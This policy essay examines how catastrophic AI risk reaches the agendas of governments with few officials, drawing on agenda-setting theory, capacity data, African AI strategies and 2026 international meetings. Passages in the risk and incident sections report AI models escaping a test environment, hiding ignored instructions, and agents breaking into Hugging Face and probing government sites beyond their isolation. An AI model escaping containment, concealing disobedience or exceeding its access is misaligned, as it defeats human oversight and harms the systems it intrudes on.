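# Agenda-setting for AI risk in governments with limited administrative capacity

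## Agenda-setting, administrative capacity and catastrophic AI risk

Agenda-setting is the process by which a problem gets onto the policy agenda, the short list of matters that a government's officials are seriously working on. The list is short everywhere because ministers have limited time, and it is shortest where few people can do the analysis. A communications ministry, for example, might have four digital-policy officers, who are already drafting a data protection rule, answering the minister's questions about mobile coverage and preparing for a regional meeting. Suppose they are then asked to look into the chance that frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, could contribute to a disaster. A few companies in a few countries build those systems, and nobody in the ministry can inspect one. Any time the officers spend on the question also leaves less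 for the data protection rule.

Such officers get contradictory advice from senior people. Indermit Gill, the World Bank's chief economist, argues in his foreword to *World Development Report 2026* (2026) that developing countries should let rich ones worry about whether AI will doom humanity, and should ask instead whether they will once more be late to a technological revolution. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN envoy for digital technologies, told reporters in November 2026 that "the risk can travel anywhere" while many countries lack the capacity to deal with it, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). They disagree partly about the risk and partly about what a small staff should work on.

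### From a mention to a working rule

At the UN General Assembly in 2026, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, up from three in 2017. That figure counts mentions, and sustained attention is harder to get. AI risk is on a government's agenda only once a named official is responsible for it, has time to work on it and must report back at the next meeting. Adopting a policy, such as a law, a budget line or an instruction to an agency, is a further step, and carrying it out is another.

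An issue can stall at any of these points. The gap between adoption and practice is the easiest to overlook, because a published law seems to settle the issue. *From Maturity Models to Ground Truth* (Albayaydh and Flechais, 2026) sketches a household in Amman where a smart camera films a domestic worker. Jordan has a data protection law and a national cybersecurity strategy, yet the worker may not be able to name any authority that would take her complaint. The steps can also happen out of order. A government may copy a neighbour's law to satisfy a donor, even though no official has ever given the problem much thought.

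Which AI issue gets attention also matters. A ministry may work hard on AI for tax collection or crop advice without ever discussing catastrophic risk.

### Three streams and a policy window

*Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, by the political scientist John Kingdon, gives the best-known account of how issues reach the agenda. Kingdon described three streams that run through a government at the same time and largely independently. In the problem stream, people come to see a condition as something the government should fix. In the policy stream, specialists develop proposals, sometimes years before anyone wants them. The politics stream consists of elections, public mood and shifts in who holds power. An issue moves onto the agenda when a "policy entrepreneur" joins all three streams during a "policy window", a brief opportunity to do so.

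Suppose that the ferries between two islands have sailed overloaded for years. Everybody knows, but nobody treats it as the ministry's business. Then one capsizes, and the deaths make people see a familiar condition as a problem. The port authority already has a four-page draft rule, with costings, that would require captains to file a passenger list before sailing. An election is three months away and the transport minister wants to act. A port officer who brings the minister the draft that week may well get a rule. Without the draft, there would probably have been a commission of inquiry and brief press coverage. If the minister's family had owned the ferry line, nothing might have happened even with the draft.

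Kingdon based the theory on the US federal government, where each stream has many full-time people, such as congressional staff, agency scientists, lobbyists and think-tank staff. Later scholars have applied it to other countries, and some now assign each stream its own kind of group, with experts defining problems, promoters of particular policy tools supplying remedies and coalitions of advocates working on the politics. A ministry with four digital-policy officers can hardly fill one of those groups, so the same person may have to spot the problem, write the proposal and judge whether the minister is receptive.

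In governments with limited administrative capacity, the policy stream will probably tend to fail first, so policy windows will open and close with no draft ready. Many of the drafts that do appear will probably come from outside donors, regional bodies or foreign advocates, who have already paired the problem with a remedy. Both points are inferences rather than findings of Kingdon's.

### What administrative capacity consists of

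Administrative capacity is a government's ability to analyse, decide and carry out policy with the staff, skills, money and data it has. Staff numbers are the most visible part, but staff also need the skills to read an AI developer's safety report and notice what is missing from it. Money pays for salaries, testing, travel and outside advice. Without data, officials cannot tell how many of the country's hospitals depend on one foreign cloud provider. Capacity also depends on staff staying in post, since an officer who leaves for a bank after eighteen months takes their training with them.

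The World Bank's *How are governments using AI?* summarises a survey of 60 economies, which found that problems with data quality, skills, policies, old computer systems and oversight persistently hinder governments' own use of AI. An agency that lacks the skills and data to use an AI system will also struggle to judge its dangers.

Measuring capacity is harder than listing its parts. The most widely used instrument in computer security is the Cybersecurity Capacity Maturity Model for Nations, which its developers and partners have applied more than 120 times in over 85 countries. It covers five dimensions: policy and strategy; culture and society; education, training and skills; law and regulation; and standards, organisations and technologies. Assessors score each dimension on a five-stage scale, from "start-up" to "dynamic", mainly through workshops with officials, regulators, companies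 and civil-society groups. As Albayaydh and Flechais point out, the method records what people inside institutions can vouch for. A country can score well on public awareness for having run a campaign, regardless of how many people heard it. National rankings of AI readiness call for even more caution. Albayaydh and Flechais cite a comparison of seven such indexes whose average correlation with one another was only 33 to 47 percent.

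Low administrative capacity is loosely correlated with poverty. The World Bank reports that 43 percent of data protection authorities in low-income countries strongly disagreed that their budgets were sufficient, compared with 15 percent in high-income countries. Because the regulators were assessing their own budgets, and few regulators anywhere think they have too much money, the difference between the groups is more informative than either figure. Regulators in wealthy countries can also lack capacity. The Alan Turing Institute, a British research body, found that British regulators in health, finance, competition and communications had too little AI-specific knowledge.

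Population size is also a poor guide to administrative capacity. Singapore has fewer people than Laos and runs an AI safety programme that advises its neighbours. Brazil, with over 200 million people, has committed about $4.25 billion to a national AI plan through 2028, but Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026), in *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, put the share for oversight and governance at less than 0.5%. That is at most about $21 million over several years.

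Galdon Clavell and Magaard draw a stronger conclusion from figures like these, that the shortage of AI scrutiny in poorer countries is at root a funding problem. They argue that capacity grows where there is funded demand for it, and that nobody with leverage currently demands checks on the systems in use. They write for Eticas, which carries out such checks and would benefit from that demand, but the argument still has force. If they are right, specialists are scarce partly because the issue has been left off the agenda, and a government that took it seriously could hire or train some. But training a specialist takes years, and a policy window may stay open for only a few months.

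### Incident teams and safety institutes

Amandeep Singh Gill told reporters that high-income countries have 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six. These teams receive reports of computer security incidents and coordinate the response. In a poor country, such a team may be the only public body likely to notice an AI-assisted attack as it happens.

The World Bank, which Gill was citing, makes a narrower claim. High-income countries host more than 500 such teams, while six low-income countries have a team that belongs to the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), a global membership body. These figures should not be quoted as a ratio, because the first counts teams and the second counts countries, and a country can have a working team that never joined FIRST. The data are also older than the report, since they come from the World Bank's *Digital First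 Responders* (2024).

The shortage looks real. The World Bank (2025), again drawing on FIRST, reported that five of 22 countries in Western and Central Africa and ten of 26 in Eastern and Southern Africa had at least one operational team in 2024. Several of those fifteen are middle-income countries, which is why the total can exceed six. World Bank experts quoted in Biometric Update's *World Bank experts urge more investment in DPI security resilience* said that only 20 percent of low-income countries have a fully functional team.

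AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced AI systems and advise governments on the risks, are rarer still. Britain's institute, AISI (2026), lists ten members of their international network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Only Kenya clearly belongs among states with limited administrative capacity. Galdon Clavell and Magaard count eleven members and name Kenya and Singapore as the only two from the Global South, but Singapore is rich and its government is well staffed.

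Galdon Clavell and Magaard estimate that institutes in the network have an average budget of 10 million dollars and a few dozen staff. That is small for a body meant to test the products of the world's largest technology companies, but the staff is still several times larger than the ministry's four-officer digital-policy team. They add that these institutes concentrate on frontier models and have no mandate to examine AI systems already used in welfare offices or hospitals, so a government that copied the design would still have nobody monitoring those systems.

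### Laos

Orlowski's *AI Governance in the Lao PDR* records an October 2025 workshop on AI governance in Vientiane, attended by officials, academics and company representatives. By then, the Lao government had drafted a national AI strategy but not adopted it. The draft has seven pillars, from legislation to international cooperation, and proposes to bring AI into nine sectors. Laos ranked 125th of 172 countries on one index of government AI readiness, though such indexes disagree.

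Participants described weaknesses that are more informative than the rank: too little computing power, too few technical experts and teachers, a lack of materials in Lao, and limited coordination between ministries. For much of the rule-writing, they looked to the ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics, which Laos could adapt with fewer resources than it would need to draft its own. Participants were split about evenly on whether to work on many things at once or finish a few first.

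AI in general has received sustained attention in Laos, where policy was still in draft at the time of the workshop. But catastrophic risk is not among the draft strategy's five stated ambitions. The closest is to mitigate "ethics, social and security risks". Adding catastrophic risk would require time from people who were already responsible for seven pillars and nine sectors.

### Catastrophic AI risk and how it can arrive

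Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that advanced AI causes or enables harm on the scale of mass death, the collapse of essential systems or a lasting loss of human control. This definition excludes many serious complaints about AI, such as biased welfare scoring and lost call-centre jobs. Three overlapping routes lead to harm on that scale.

Misuse occurs when a person or group uses AI to do damage they could not do before. The most readily available examples come from computer security. According to the World Bank, AI can cut the time needed to find an unknown software flaw and write code to exploit it from days to a few minutes. Mythos, a model whose release the American company Anthropic restricted in 2026, reportedly found and exploited such flaws in every major web browser tested and in Linux, the open-source code that much of modern computing runs on. Attackers have already used commercial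 AI models against government agencies, including Mexico's. Defenders can use the same abilities to find flaws first, but this helps only where someone is employed to install the fixes. No recorded incident has come close to causing mass death, and the claim that such attacks could become catastrophic remains an inference from how fast the tools are improving.

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its developers' intentions and people cannot stop it. The World Bank again cites Mythos, which got out of its test environment, reached the internet and published an account of its escape. Anthropic also reported that the model sometimes ignored instructions and hid this. These incidents are evidence that containment can fail, but only weak evidence that people could not regain control, since Anthropic noticed and disclosed them.

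The remaining route is the failure of essential systems such as electricity, payments or hospitals, either because AI built into them malfunctions or because an attack brings them down. In 2022 criminals hit several ministries in Costa Rica with ransomware, software that locks a victim's data until someone pays. The government declared a national emergency, and the economy suffered substantial losses. The attack came before today's AI tools and the country recovered, so it does not meet the definition of a catastrophe, but it suggests how little it can take to stop a small state from functioning.

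A country that builds no frontier AI is still exposed to misuse, failures of essential systems and loss of control, though its officials can do more about some of these risks than others. Misuse can affect any state with networked services, and the harm depends partly on whether anyone in the country detects the attack and responds. Imported software and foreign cloud services can cause essential systems to fail, but a government can at least list and back up the software and services it uses. Loss of control would begin wherever developers train and run the most capable systems. A ministry in Vientiane or Bridgetown has no such developer to inspect, and any influence it has comes through international agreements.

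Most such states have not taken part in those agreements. A 2024 United Nations count, reproduced by the World Bank, covered seven AI governance initiatives outside the UN system. Seven countries, all high-income, had joined every initiative, and 118 had joined none. The 118 included 48 of the 54 states in the African group and 25 of the 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean. The count excluded purely regional initiatives, in which some of these governments have been more active.

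## How much attention these governments give to AI risk now

The main studies rely on public documents such as leaders' speeches and published strategies, and they found much discussion of AI's potential economic benefits, some of its everyday harms and very little of catastrophe. These documents are a more direct guide to a government's concerns than its membership in international AI initiatives, because a government that has joined none may still be worried about AI but have nobody to send to the meetings.

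### Speeches and strategies in Africa

*Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (Iluobe and Selvan, 2026) covers 35 speeches, press releases and public statements about AI that ten African governments and the African Union issued between 2023 and 2026. It also covers the AI strategies or policy frameworks of thirteen countries and the African Union. Nine countries appear in both sets, including Nigeria, Kenya, Ethiopia and Morocco.

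Iluobe and Selvan divide the dangers into proximate and structural risks. Proximate risks come from AI systems already in use, and include disinformation, biased decisions, surveillance and cybercrime. A government can address these with domestic rules and pressure on companies. Structural risks build up more slowly and cross borders. They include a few states or companies gaining too much power through AI, democratic oversight weakening, and advanced systems pursuing goals that conflict with human welfare. Iluobe and Selvan rank neither kind above the other, and they see the two as connected because disinformation can weaken the oversight that keeps power in check.

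Catastrophic AI risk does not fall entirely within either the proximate or the structural category. An AI-assisted attack that shut down a country's hospitals would be cybercrime, which is a proximate risk. Dependence on a foreign cloud provider is a structural risk, but it may never kill anyone. A government that ignored structural risk could still help protect against a catastrophe, for instance by paying for an incident response team.

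Iluobe and Selvan rated the documents by hand because they judged the set too small and too varied for software to sort reliably. For each strategy, they assessed its tone (enthusiastic, instrumental or cautious), its emphasis on development, the prominence of safety, and how specific it was about institutions, monitoring and enforcement. They also gave each government's speeches one of three labels. "Development champions" present AI mainly as a source of growth, "governance advocates" put more weight on ethics and regulation, and "strategic balancers" combine ambition with some substantive discussion of risk.

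All thirteen strategies rated high on development, as did every government's speeches except Morocco's, which rated medium. Nigeria hopes AI will help it become a trillion-dollar economy, and Rwanda wants to be the continent's AI hub. The strategies' safety ratings varied much more. Two were high, four medium-high, one medium and six low.

When the documents discuss risk at all, they overwhelmingly discuss proximate risk. Iluobe and Selvan write in their findings that structural risks receive little attention, but in their conclusion that these risks seem to receive none. The first claim is safer, because they also report that Kenya's strategy names "platform power" and "data colonialism" as problems, and both come close to their definition of structural risk.

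### Morocco, Nigeria and Côte d'Ivoire

The AI strategies of Morocco, Nigeria and Côte d'Ivoire all rated high on development but differed on safety. Iluobe and Selvan judged all three strategies substantive. Morocco's is cautious in tone, and both the strategy and the country's speeches rated high on safety. Iluobe and Selvan think no other African country has gone further in stressing the risks of advanced AI. Nigeria's strategy also rated high on safety, because it sets out a formal way of assessing risks and sorts them into categories, but the country's speeches rated only medium. Côte d'Ivoire was enthusiastic, and its strategy and speeches both rated low on safety.

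Ethiopia's strategy rated medium-high on safety and its speeches rated low, a wider gap than Nigeria's. Its prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, has said that "our slumber worries me more than AI". Speeches may be a better guide to agenda-setting than strategies, because specialists can put a risk section into a strategy without the minister taking an interest in it, while a leader who keeps returning to a subject has usually chosen to.

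*Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) provides a partial check on these ratings. It scored 135 countries on evidence from November 2023 to September 2025. On trust and safety, Nigeria scored 63 out of 100, Morocco 52 and Côte d'Ivoire 31, which fits the contrast in their ratings. Other scores fit less well. Egypt, whose strategy Iluobe and Selvan rated low on safety, scored 48, while Rwanda, which they rated medium-high, scored 31. Some disagreement is natural because the two studies measure different things, but only the high ratings for Nigeria and Morocco look well supported.

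There are other reasons to treat the ratings as rough:

- Iluobe and Selvan do not report having rated the documents separately and compared results, so nobody knows how often a second reader would have agreed. Kenya's "platform power" is the sort of case on which readers might differ.
- Thirty-five documents from eleven bodies is about three each, and a single unusual speech could change a country's label.
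- They left out some material because of language, which may matter most for countries such as Morocco and Côte d'Ivoire, where officials often work in Arabic or French.
- Their tables give each country a single safety rating, so a reader cannot check how much of it comes from proximate risk and how much from structural risk.
- They give the number of national strategies as twelve in the introduction and thirteen in the methods section. Their table lists thirteen.

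The sample also leans towards governments that are already interested in AI. *State of AI Policy in Africa 2025* (Onunwa and Shehu, 2025) counted about 34 African countries that had released no AI policy or roadmap by October 2025. Iluobe and Selvan accept this and infer that the continent as a whole probably pays less attention to safety than their sample does, which seems right. They also openly advocate more attention to safety, and they thank participants at a conference of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI catastrophe as a priority. This is one more reason to want a second reader, though it does not make their ratings wrong.

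### What the 26.8 percent covers

*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 11 of the 41 African states measured (26.8 percent) showed any concrete activity on AI "safety, accuracy or reliability". The data come from the first edition of the Global Index and cover November 2021 to November 2023, so half of the period was before the release of ChatGPT.

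The 26.8 percent figure probably overstates how many African governments were thinking about catastrophe in those years. A country counted if researchers found a government framework, a government action or work by a non-state group, so a university project could be enough. Only Kenya had all three, and its framework was a passage in a digital masterplan calling for a future AI strategy that would ensure systems were safe. The subject was also so broad that a rule requiring a diagnostic tool to be accurate would qualify. The evidence for Morocco included a report from its National Human Rights Council that urged "human rights by design".

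The African Union has gone further than most of its members. According to Segun and colleagues, the eleventh of fifteen areas for action in the Union's 2024 strategy is technical standards for AI safety and security. Under that heading, the Union asks governments to develop rules for "advanced and complex AI systems" and proposes a yearly conference on AI safety and a group of experts on AI, peace and security. It has since appointed the experts, so at least a few people now have the job of thinking about severe harm. National governments would still have to turn the rest into policy.

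Even people who want Africa to do more about AI safety write little about loss of control. Segun and colleagues mention it in a heading, but under that heading they discuss military drones, arms trafficking and extremist groups that use AI for propaganda, not AI systems that escape their developers' control.

### Asia, Latin America and the Caribbean

The table compares regions using figures from the 2026 index by Adams and colleagues. It gives the share of countries in each region that have an adopted framework covering AI safety and security, the share whose governments have taken some action on it, and the share that have taken action on AI literacy.

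| Region (countries) | Safety framework | Safety action | AI literacy action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa (39) | 21% | 21% | 54% |
| Caribbean (8) | 13% | 25% | 50% |
| South and Central America (14) | 57% | 7% | 71% |
| Asia and Oceania (30) | 53% | 43% | 70% |
| Europe (32) | 84% | 66% | 75% |

Africa's 21 percent is lower than the earlier 26.8 percent, but this does not show that attention has fallen, because the new figure leaves out non-state groups and covers a slightly different set of countries and topics. Five of the eight African countries that now have a safety framework have gained it since the first edition: Côte d'Ivoire, Ethiopia, Libya, Morocco and Nigeria. The 2026 index does not independently confirm what Segun and colleagues found, because six of its seven authors also worked on their paper.

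South and Central America has the widest gap between written policy and action. Eight of its fourteen countries have adopted a framework that covers AI safety, but the researchers found further action on it by only one government. Ten countries have run AI literacy programmes. Peru has the broadest binding rules in the Global South, in a 2025 decree that covers thirteen of the index's seventeen policy topics. The decree requires human rights impact assessments for AI used in hiring, education and essential services, all immediate concerns.

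The average for Asia and Oceania is a weak guide to poorer governments, because it includes Japan, Australia, South Korea and Singapore. Trust and safety scores vary widely between countries: Pakistan scored 61, above Singapore's 55, while Bangladesh scored 33, Cambodia 22 and Laos 19. On AI policy as a whole, Laos, whose strategy is still in draft, scored 0.61 out of 100. Bangladesh recently passed a cybersecurity ordinance that criminalizes using digital tools, expressly including AI, to create or spread certain harmful content. As in Peru, the lawmakers were thinking of harms that people already complain about.

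None of these figures measures attention to catastrophic risk. Adams and colleagues describe the safety rules they found as mostly technical, concerned with whether systems are robust, reliable and secure against misuse. They think governments give too little attention to the people AI already hurts, and they found credible evidence that 35 of the 135 governments had used AI in ways that pose unacceptable risks. More than half of these cases involved mass biometric surveillance. Iluobe and Selvan want more attention to long-term dangers. Both groups consider current efforts inadequate, but they would give a small staff different priorities.

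### Public worry

Ministers may take more interest in a risk if voters do. In September 2026 the African technology site TechCabal published *Could AI threaten humanity?*, for which Adoyi (2026) asked eight people whether AI could threaten humanity, perhaps even by killing everyone. The article shows that African media are discussing the question, but eight people chosen by a journalist cannot show how common the worry is.

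A useful survey would ask people to rank AI against prices, jobs and clinics. Many people will say they are worried about AI if asked directly, but this gives a minister little evidence of whether they would notice if the government did nothing about it.

### Why the attention is low

The simplest explanation is that these governments have more urgent things to do. Iluobe and Selvan quote the Nigerian businessman Tony Elumelu as saying that Africa should not even be talking about AI while it lacks common access to electricity. A minister who agrees may have considered AI risk and deliberately given it low priority. Whether that would be a mistake depends on what attention to AI risk would achieve and what it would displace. But this explanation assumes that someone weighed AI risk against other priorities, and Iluobe and Selvan cite no document in which a government did so.

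Regional averages for trust and safety, such as 63 for Europe and 26 for Africa, fit a related view that AI safety is a luxury good, meaning that countries give it more attention as they grow richer. Individual countries often do not fit this pattern. Barbados scored 15 and Antigua and Barbuda 13, far below Nigeria and Pakistan, although both countries are much richer per person. They also have very small civil services, so the number of available officials may matter more than national income. The scores are an indirect test, since they partly reflect general conditions such as cybersecurity and data protection.

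Iluobe and Selvan object to the luxury view because disinformation, surveillance and job losses are already happening in Africa. These harms are a good reason to take proximate risks seriously, but governments already discuss those risks, and the objection does not explain why they neglect structural ones. Iluobe and Selvan argue more convincingly that dependence on foreign technology is growing now and will be hard to reverse, so waiting until a country is richer also does harm.

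They also suggest that proximate risks attract attention because they have identifiable victims, who complain and put pressure on politicians. Sometimes the politicians are the victims, as when somebody circulates a faked recording of a candidate. Nobody can yet point to a victim of a misaligned superhuman system. The index gives this idea mixed support. In it, 51 percent of countries have rules on technical safety and 36 percent have rules on AI-generated misinformation and violence, the opposite of what we would expect if visible victims drove policy. Government action fits the idea better in some regions. In South and Central America, three governments have acted on misinformation and violence and one on technical safety. In the Caribbean, four have acted on the former and two on the latter. It is easy to add a line about secure and reliable AI to a strategy, but a government is more likely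 to spend staff time on something people are angry about.

The absence of victims cannot be the whole explanation, however, because Britain and Japan set up AI safety institutes without waiting for a catastrophe. They had specialists who could describe the danger to ministers, and many poorer governments have no such specialists.

Technology companies may also be steering governments away from the subject. Iluobe and Selvan cite research by Khanal and colleagues on how large firms influence which issues governments treat as priorities. Investment gives these firms leverage. According to Segun and colleagues, Huawei plans to invest $430 million in African data centres, and Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 announced a $1 billion package for Kenya in 2024. Yet Kenya's strategy rated medium-high on safety, and the country is the only African member of the international network of safety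 institutes. One country's example is not enough to refute the idea, and it cannot be confirmed from speeches and strategies, which do not record what companies asked for in private.

Dependence on these companies may explain weak AI rules better than it explains silence about catastrophic risk. In a foreword to the 2026 index, Vilas Dhar, who heads the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, argues that poorer countries often leave their AI rules non-binding because they have little bargaining power over technology they cannot replace. A government in that position could still talk about catastrophic risk, which is much easier than regulating a supplier.

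Finally, many leaders hope that AI will let their countries skip stages of development, as mobile phones did for countries with few landlines. Iluobe and Selvan think that once officials see AI as a way to catch up, they start to see safety as an obstacle. This view could well lower attention to AI risk everywhere, but it does not explain the differences between countries. Nigeria's and Côte d'Ivoire's strategies emphasize development equally, yet one rated high on safety and the other low. Only Morocco's speeches combine a weaker emphasis on development with a high safety rating, as the theory would predict, and a single case is weak evidence.

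### Telling the explanations apart

More strategies and speeches will not show whether these governments have deliberately given AI risk a low priority. A strategy may leave out catastrophic risk because the minister considered it and dismissed it, had never heard of it, or was afraid of putting off an investor. Researchers could start by asking officials in confidence. If an official can say what the ministry compared AI risk with, and why the other issues came first, that supports the idea of deliberate priorities.

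Changes over time would be better evidence. Suppose a donor paid for one officer in each of several ministries to work only on severe AI risks, while similar ministries got no such post. If the subject then reached ministers, a shortage of staff had probably been holding it back. If the officers wrote good briefings and ministers ignored them, lack of staff would seem less important, and competing needs or optimism about AI would seem more important. Anyone who thinks attention to AI risk is a luxury that depends on national income would expect the posts to have little effect, since income would hardly have changed.

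Researchers can test the role of victims by comparing how governments respond to different incidents. If a cyberattack that closes a local hospital gets months of official attention and a more dangerous failure in a foreign laboratory gets a day, visible victims matter a great deal. To test the influence of companies, researchers would need successive drafts of a strategy and the dates of meetings and investment deals. If a safety section disappeared between two drafts just after a company objected to it, that would be much stronger evidence of influence than anything in the published version.

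## How the issue reaches ministers: advocates, incidents and international meetings

A government with no specialist in catastrophic AI risk will probably first hear about it from someone outside the ministry that would have to act. The issue reaches the policy agenda in four steps: someone notices the danger, someone ministers trust passes on the warning, a senior politician takes it up, and an official is assigned to work on it.

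### From a warning to a named official

The issue could reach the communications ministry with four digital-policy officers through the central bank. An engineer there reads that AI agents, meaning AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, have broken into a company abroad, and she knows that the bank's payment system has similar weaknesses. She has never met a minister, but the bank's governor sees the prime minister every month and mentions the problem at the end of a meeting about inflation. The prime minister remembers the week when card payments failed just before an election, and asks the communications minister for a plan. One of the four officers gets three months to write it and may put off work on the data protection rule until then.

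Any of these steps can fail. The engineer may assume that somebody more senior already knows. The governor may keep quiet because the story sounds like science fiction. The prime minister may believe it but see nothing to do about it, since the companies that build the systems are abroad. Failure at the last step is the easiest to miss, because a prime minister who has mentioned AI risk in a speech may feel that the government has dealt with it, even though nobody has told an officer to put other work aside.

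Ministers without technical staff have no one to ask whether a warning about AI is correct, so they have to judge the person who brings it. A central bank governor with a vague account may therefore persuade a minister more easily than a stranger with a precise one. For the same reason, a trusted person who is wrong about AI will meet little resistance.

### What gives a problem political priority

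In *Generation of political priority for global health initiatives* (2007), Jeremy Shiffman and Stephanie Smith asked why the campaign against deaths in pregnancy and childbirth, which began in Nairobi in 1987, had won so little money and attention after two decades. About half a million women a year were still dying. They define political priority as leaders actively attending to an issue and backing it with money, expertise and staff on a scale that matches its severity.

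They group the influences on priority under four headings:

- Actors: how united the advocates are, whether they have respected leaders and a strong coordinating body, and whether citizens' groups put pressure on politicians.
- Ideas: whether the advocates agree among themselves on what the problem is, and whether they describe it in a way that moves people outside their circle.
- Political context: whether a policy window is open, and whether international rules and institutions make joint action possible.
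- Issue characteristics: whether credible figures show how big the problem is, how severe it is compared with others, and whether effective remedies exist.

The campaign against maternal deaths was weak in several of these areas. Its members disagreed for years about which remedies worked, and many of the worst-affected countries kept records too poor to count maternal deaths.

AI risk is weaker still in its issue characteristics. A catastrophe that has not happened leaves no deaths to count, experts disagree about how likely one is, and nobody sells a remedy that a small government could buy. The industry leaders a minister might consult are also divided. The Romanian news agency Mediafax reported that Elon Musk and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called in September 2026 for AI development to slow down, while Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta favoured continued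 fast development (*Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*, 2026).

The political context in 2026 helped bring AI risk to ministers' attention, as a run of incidents was followed by a series of international meetings. Shiffman and Smith's framework cannot show how far this made up for the lack of data and remedies, because it does not specify how much each influence counts. Since the framework can be used to explain almost any outcome after the event, it is more useful for identifying what a campaign still lacks.

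### When one person carries the issue

In a large government, AI risk can reach ministers by several routes. If the chief scientist is not interested, a defence official, a parliamentary committee or a regulator may be. A small government may have only one or two people who both understand the subject and can get a meeting with the prime minister. If one of them decides that AI risk matters, it can be on the agenda within a week, with no rival department to object, but if they are not interested, it may never come up.

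Attention that depends on so few people is also easy to lose. A departing adviser takes their contacts and half-written plan with them. A reshuffle can give the subject to a minister who has never heard of it, and a hurricane or a debt crisis can occupy the same few officials for a year. Larger governments face these problems too, but they usually have a unit whose staff are assigned to the issue and keep working on it. In a small ministry, including the issue in one officer's job description may do more to sustain attention than a leader's enthusiasm.

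### Borrowed expertise

Several organisations in Africa and Asia try to supply the expertise these governments lack. The ILINA Program, in Nairobi, trains African researchers to work on severe risks from AI. The Global Center on AI Governance, in South Africa, produces the Global Index on Responsible AI, which gives officials figures about their own country that they could not easily collect. AI Safety Asia brings officials and researchers together and trains civil servants.

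Their work helps at different stages of agenda-setting. ILINA increases the number of people who might notice a danger, the index gives a central bank governor something to show a prime minister, and AI Safety Asia reaches officials who may be given responsibility for the issue. It is harder to establish whether any of this changes what ministries work on. The number of fellows, reports or course certificates shows how active an organisation has been, but a ministry could send its officers on a course and then give them no time to apply what they learned.

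Critics of such help can reasonably object that outside experts bring their own priorities. An organisation whose donors pay it to study catastrophe is likely to conclude that catastrophe deserves a minister's time. If nobody in the ministry can challenge that view, the ministry may simply adopt it. An officer who spends a month learning about loss of control also has less time for other problems, such as a welfare system that wrongly cuts off people's payments.

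Those who offer the help can reply that a ministry without experts already relies on outside advice about AI. That advice comes from development banks, consultants and companies that want to sell it software, all of which have their own priorities. The World Bank's chief economist, for example, has told poorer countries to leave worries about doom to rich ones. Regional researchers also raise concerns of their own rather than simply repeating those of foreign donors. Much of what Segun and colleagues wrote about AI safety in Africa concerns military drones, arms trafficking and extremist propaganda.

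Turning away one adviser would leave a ministry dependent on the others, but the original worry remains. A ministry can protect itself a little by asking who pays each adviser and by hearing from at least two who disagree. It can also ask each of them which current task its officers should drop to make room for the new one, since an adviser who has no answer has probably not thought much about the ministry.

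### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026 somebody broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models for developers around the world. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, later found that its AI agents had probably done it during a test of their hacking skills. METR, an American research group that evaluates AI systems, investigated the incident in August and reported that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack, although OpenAI was supposed to have isolated them from one another. In September the Associated Press reported that OpenAI's agents had also probed US government websites over the summer.

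These incidents gave officials real break-ins to cite, one of which the developer itself had traced to its own systems. In *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation on AI* (2026), Goldberg asked Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, what had prompted the Bridgetown summit. Gill cited AI models that had hacked into websites, including public ones, and had acted against the goals people gave them.

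In Kingdon's terms, the break-ins activated the problem stream, and the policy stream already contained proposals. Independent testing of frontier AI was a familiar idea because Britain and other countries had been running AI safety institutes for some time. Then, in September, the General Assembly brought most of the world's leaders to one city to give speeches and sign statements.

South Africa's president, Cyril Ramaphosa, has backed independent evaluation of AI twice. He proposed it at the September summit of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, and was among the first leaders to sign a call for it by Norway and Finland. He did not need a large technical staff to make the proposal, but to carry it out South Africa would have to build a team of evaluators or rely on someone else's, since it does not belong to the international network of AI safety institutes.

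It is hard to tell how much of the new attention came from the incidents, because heads of AI companies were warning about their own products in the same weeks. Six days before the General Assembly session, UN Secretary-General António Guterres had also called "runaway artificial intelligence" one of three existential threats, as Asianet Newsable reported in *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). Leaders who then spoke about AI may have been responding to the break-ins, to the companies' warnings or to Guterres, their host.

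The incidents also happened far from most of the governments that discussed them. When criminals shut down Costa Rican ministries in 2022, citizens noticed and the government had to respond. The attack on Hugging Face did not deprive anyone in Bridgetown or Vientiane of a service. A foreign ministry may mention such an incident in a speech, but local voters have little reason to ask later what their government did about it.

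### The call by Norway and Finland

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched their statement on 21 September 2026. Its text, which the President of the Republic of Finland published as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), refers to AI systems that had recently got round testing safeguards and exploited weaknesses in software. The signatories want AI to stay under human direction and control, and they make three requests:

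- Companies should adopt transparent safety procedures, test models before release and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks.
- Governments and regional bodies should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that countries in every region can draw on scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN member states should explore a new international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI systems cross certain levels of capability.

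None of this is binding. *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (Hindustan Times, 2026) noted that the signatories did not create an agency or say which levels of capability would trigger a meeting. The newspaper counted 22 political leaders at the launch, none from the United States, China, Britain or France. By 20 November the number had risen to 32 states and the European Commission, according to Global Issues.

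Few of the early signatories lead governments with limited administrative capacity. Asianet Newsable named eighteen countries besides Norway and Finland, of which only Kenya and South Africa are in Africa and none is in Latin America or the Caribbean. The request for access to expertise in every region would mainly benefit countries not on the list.

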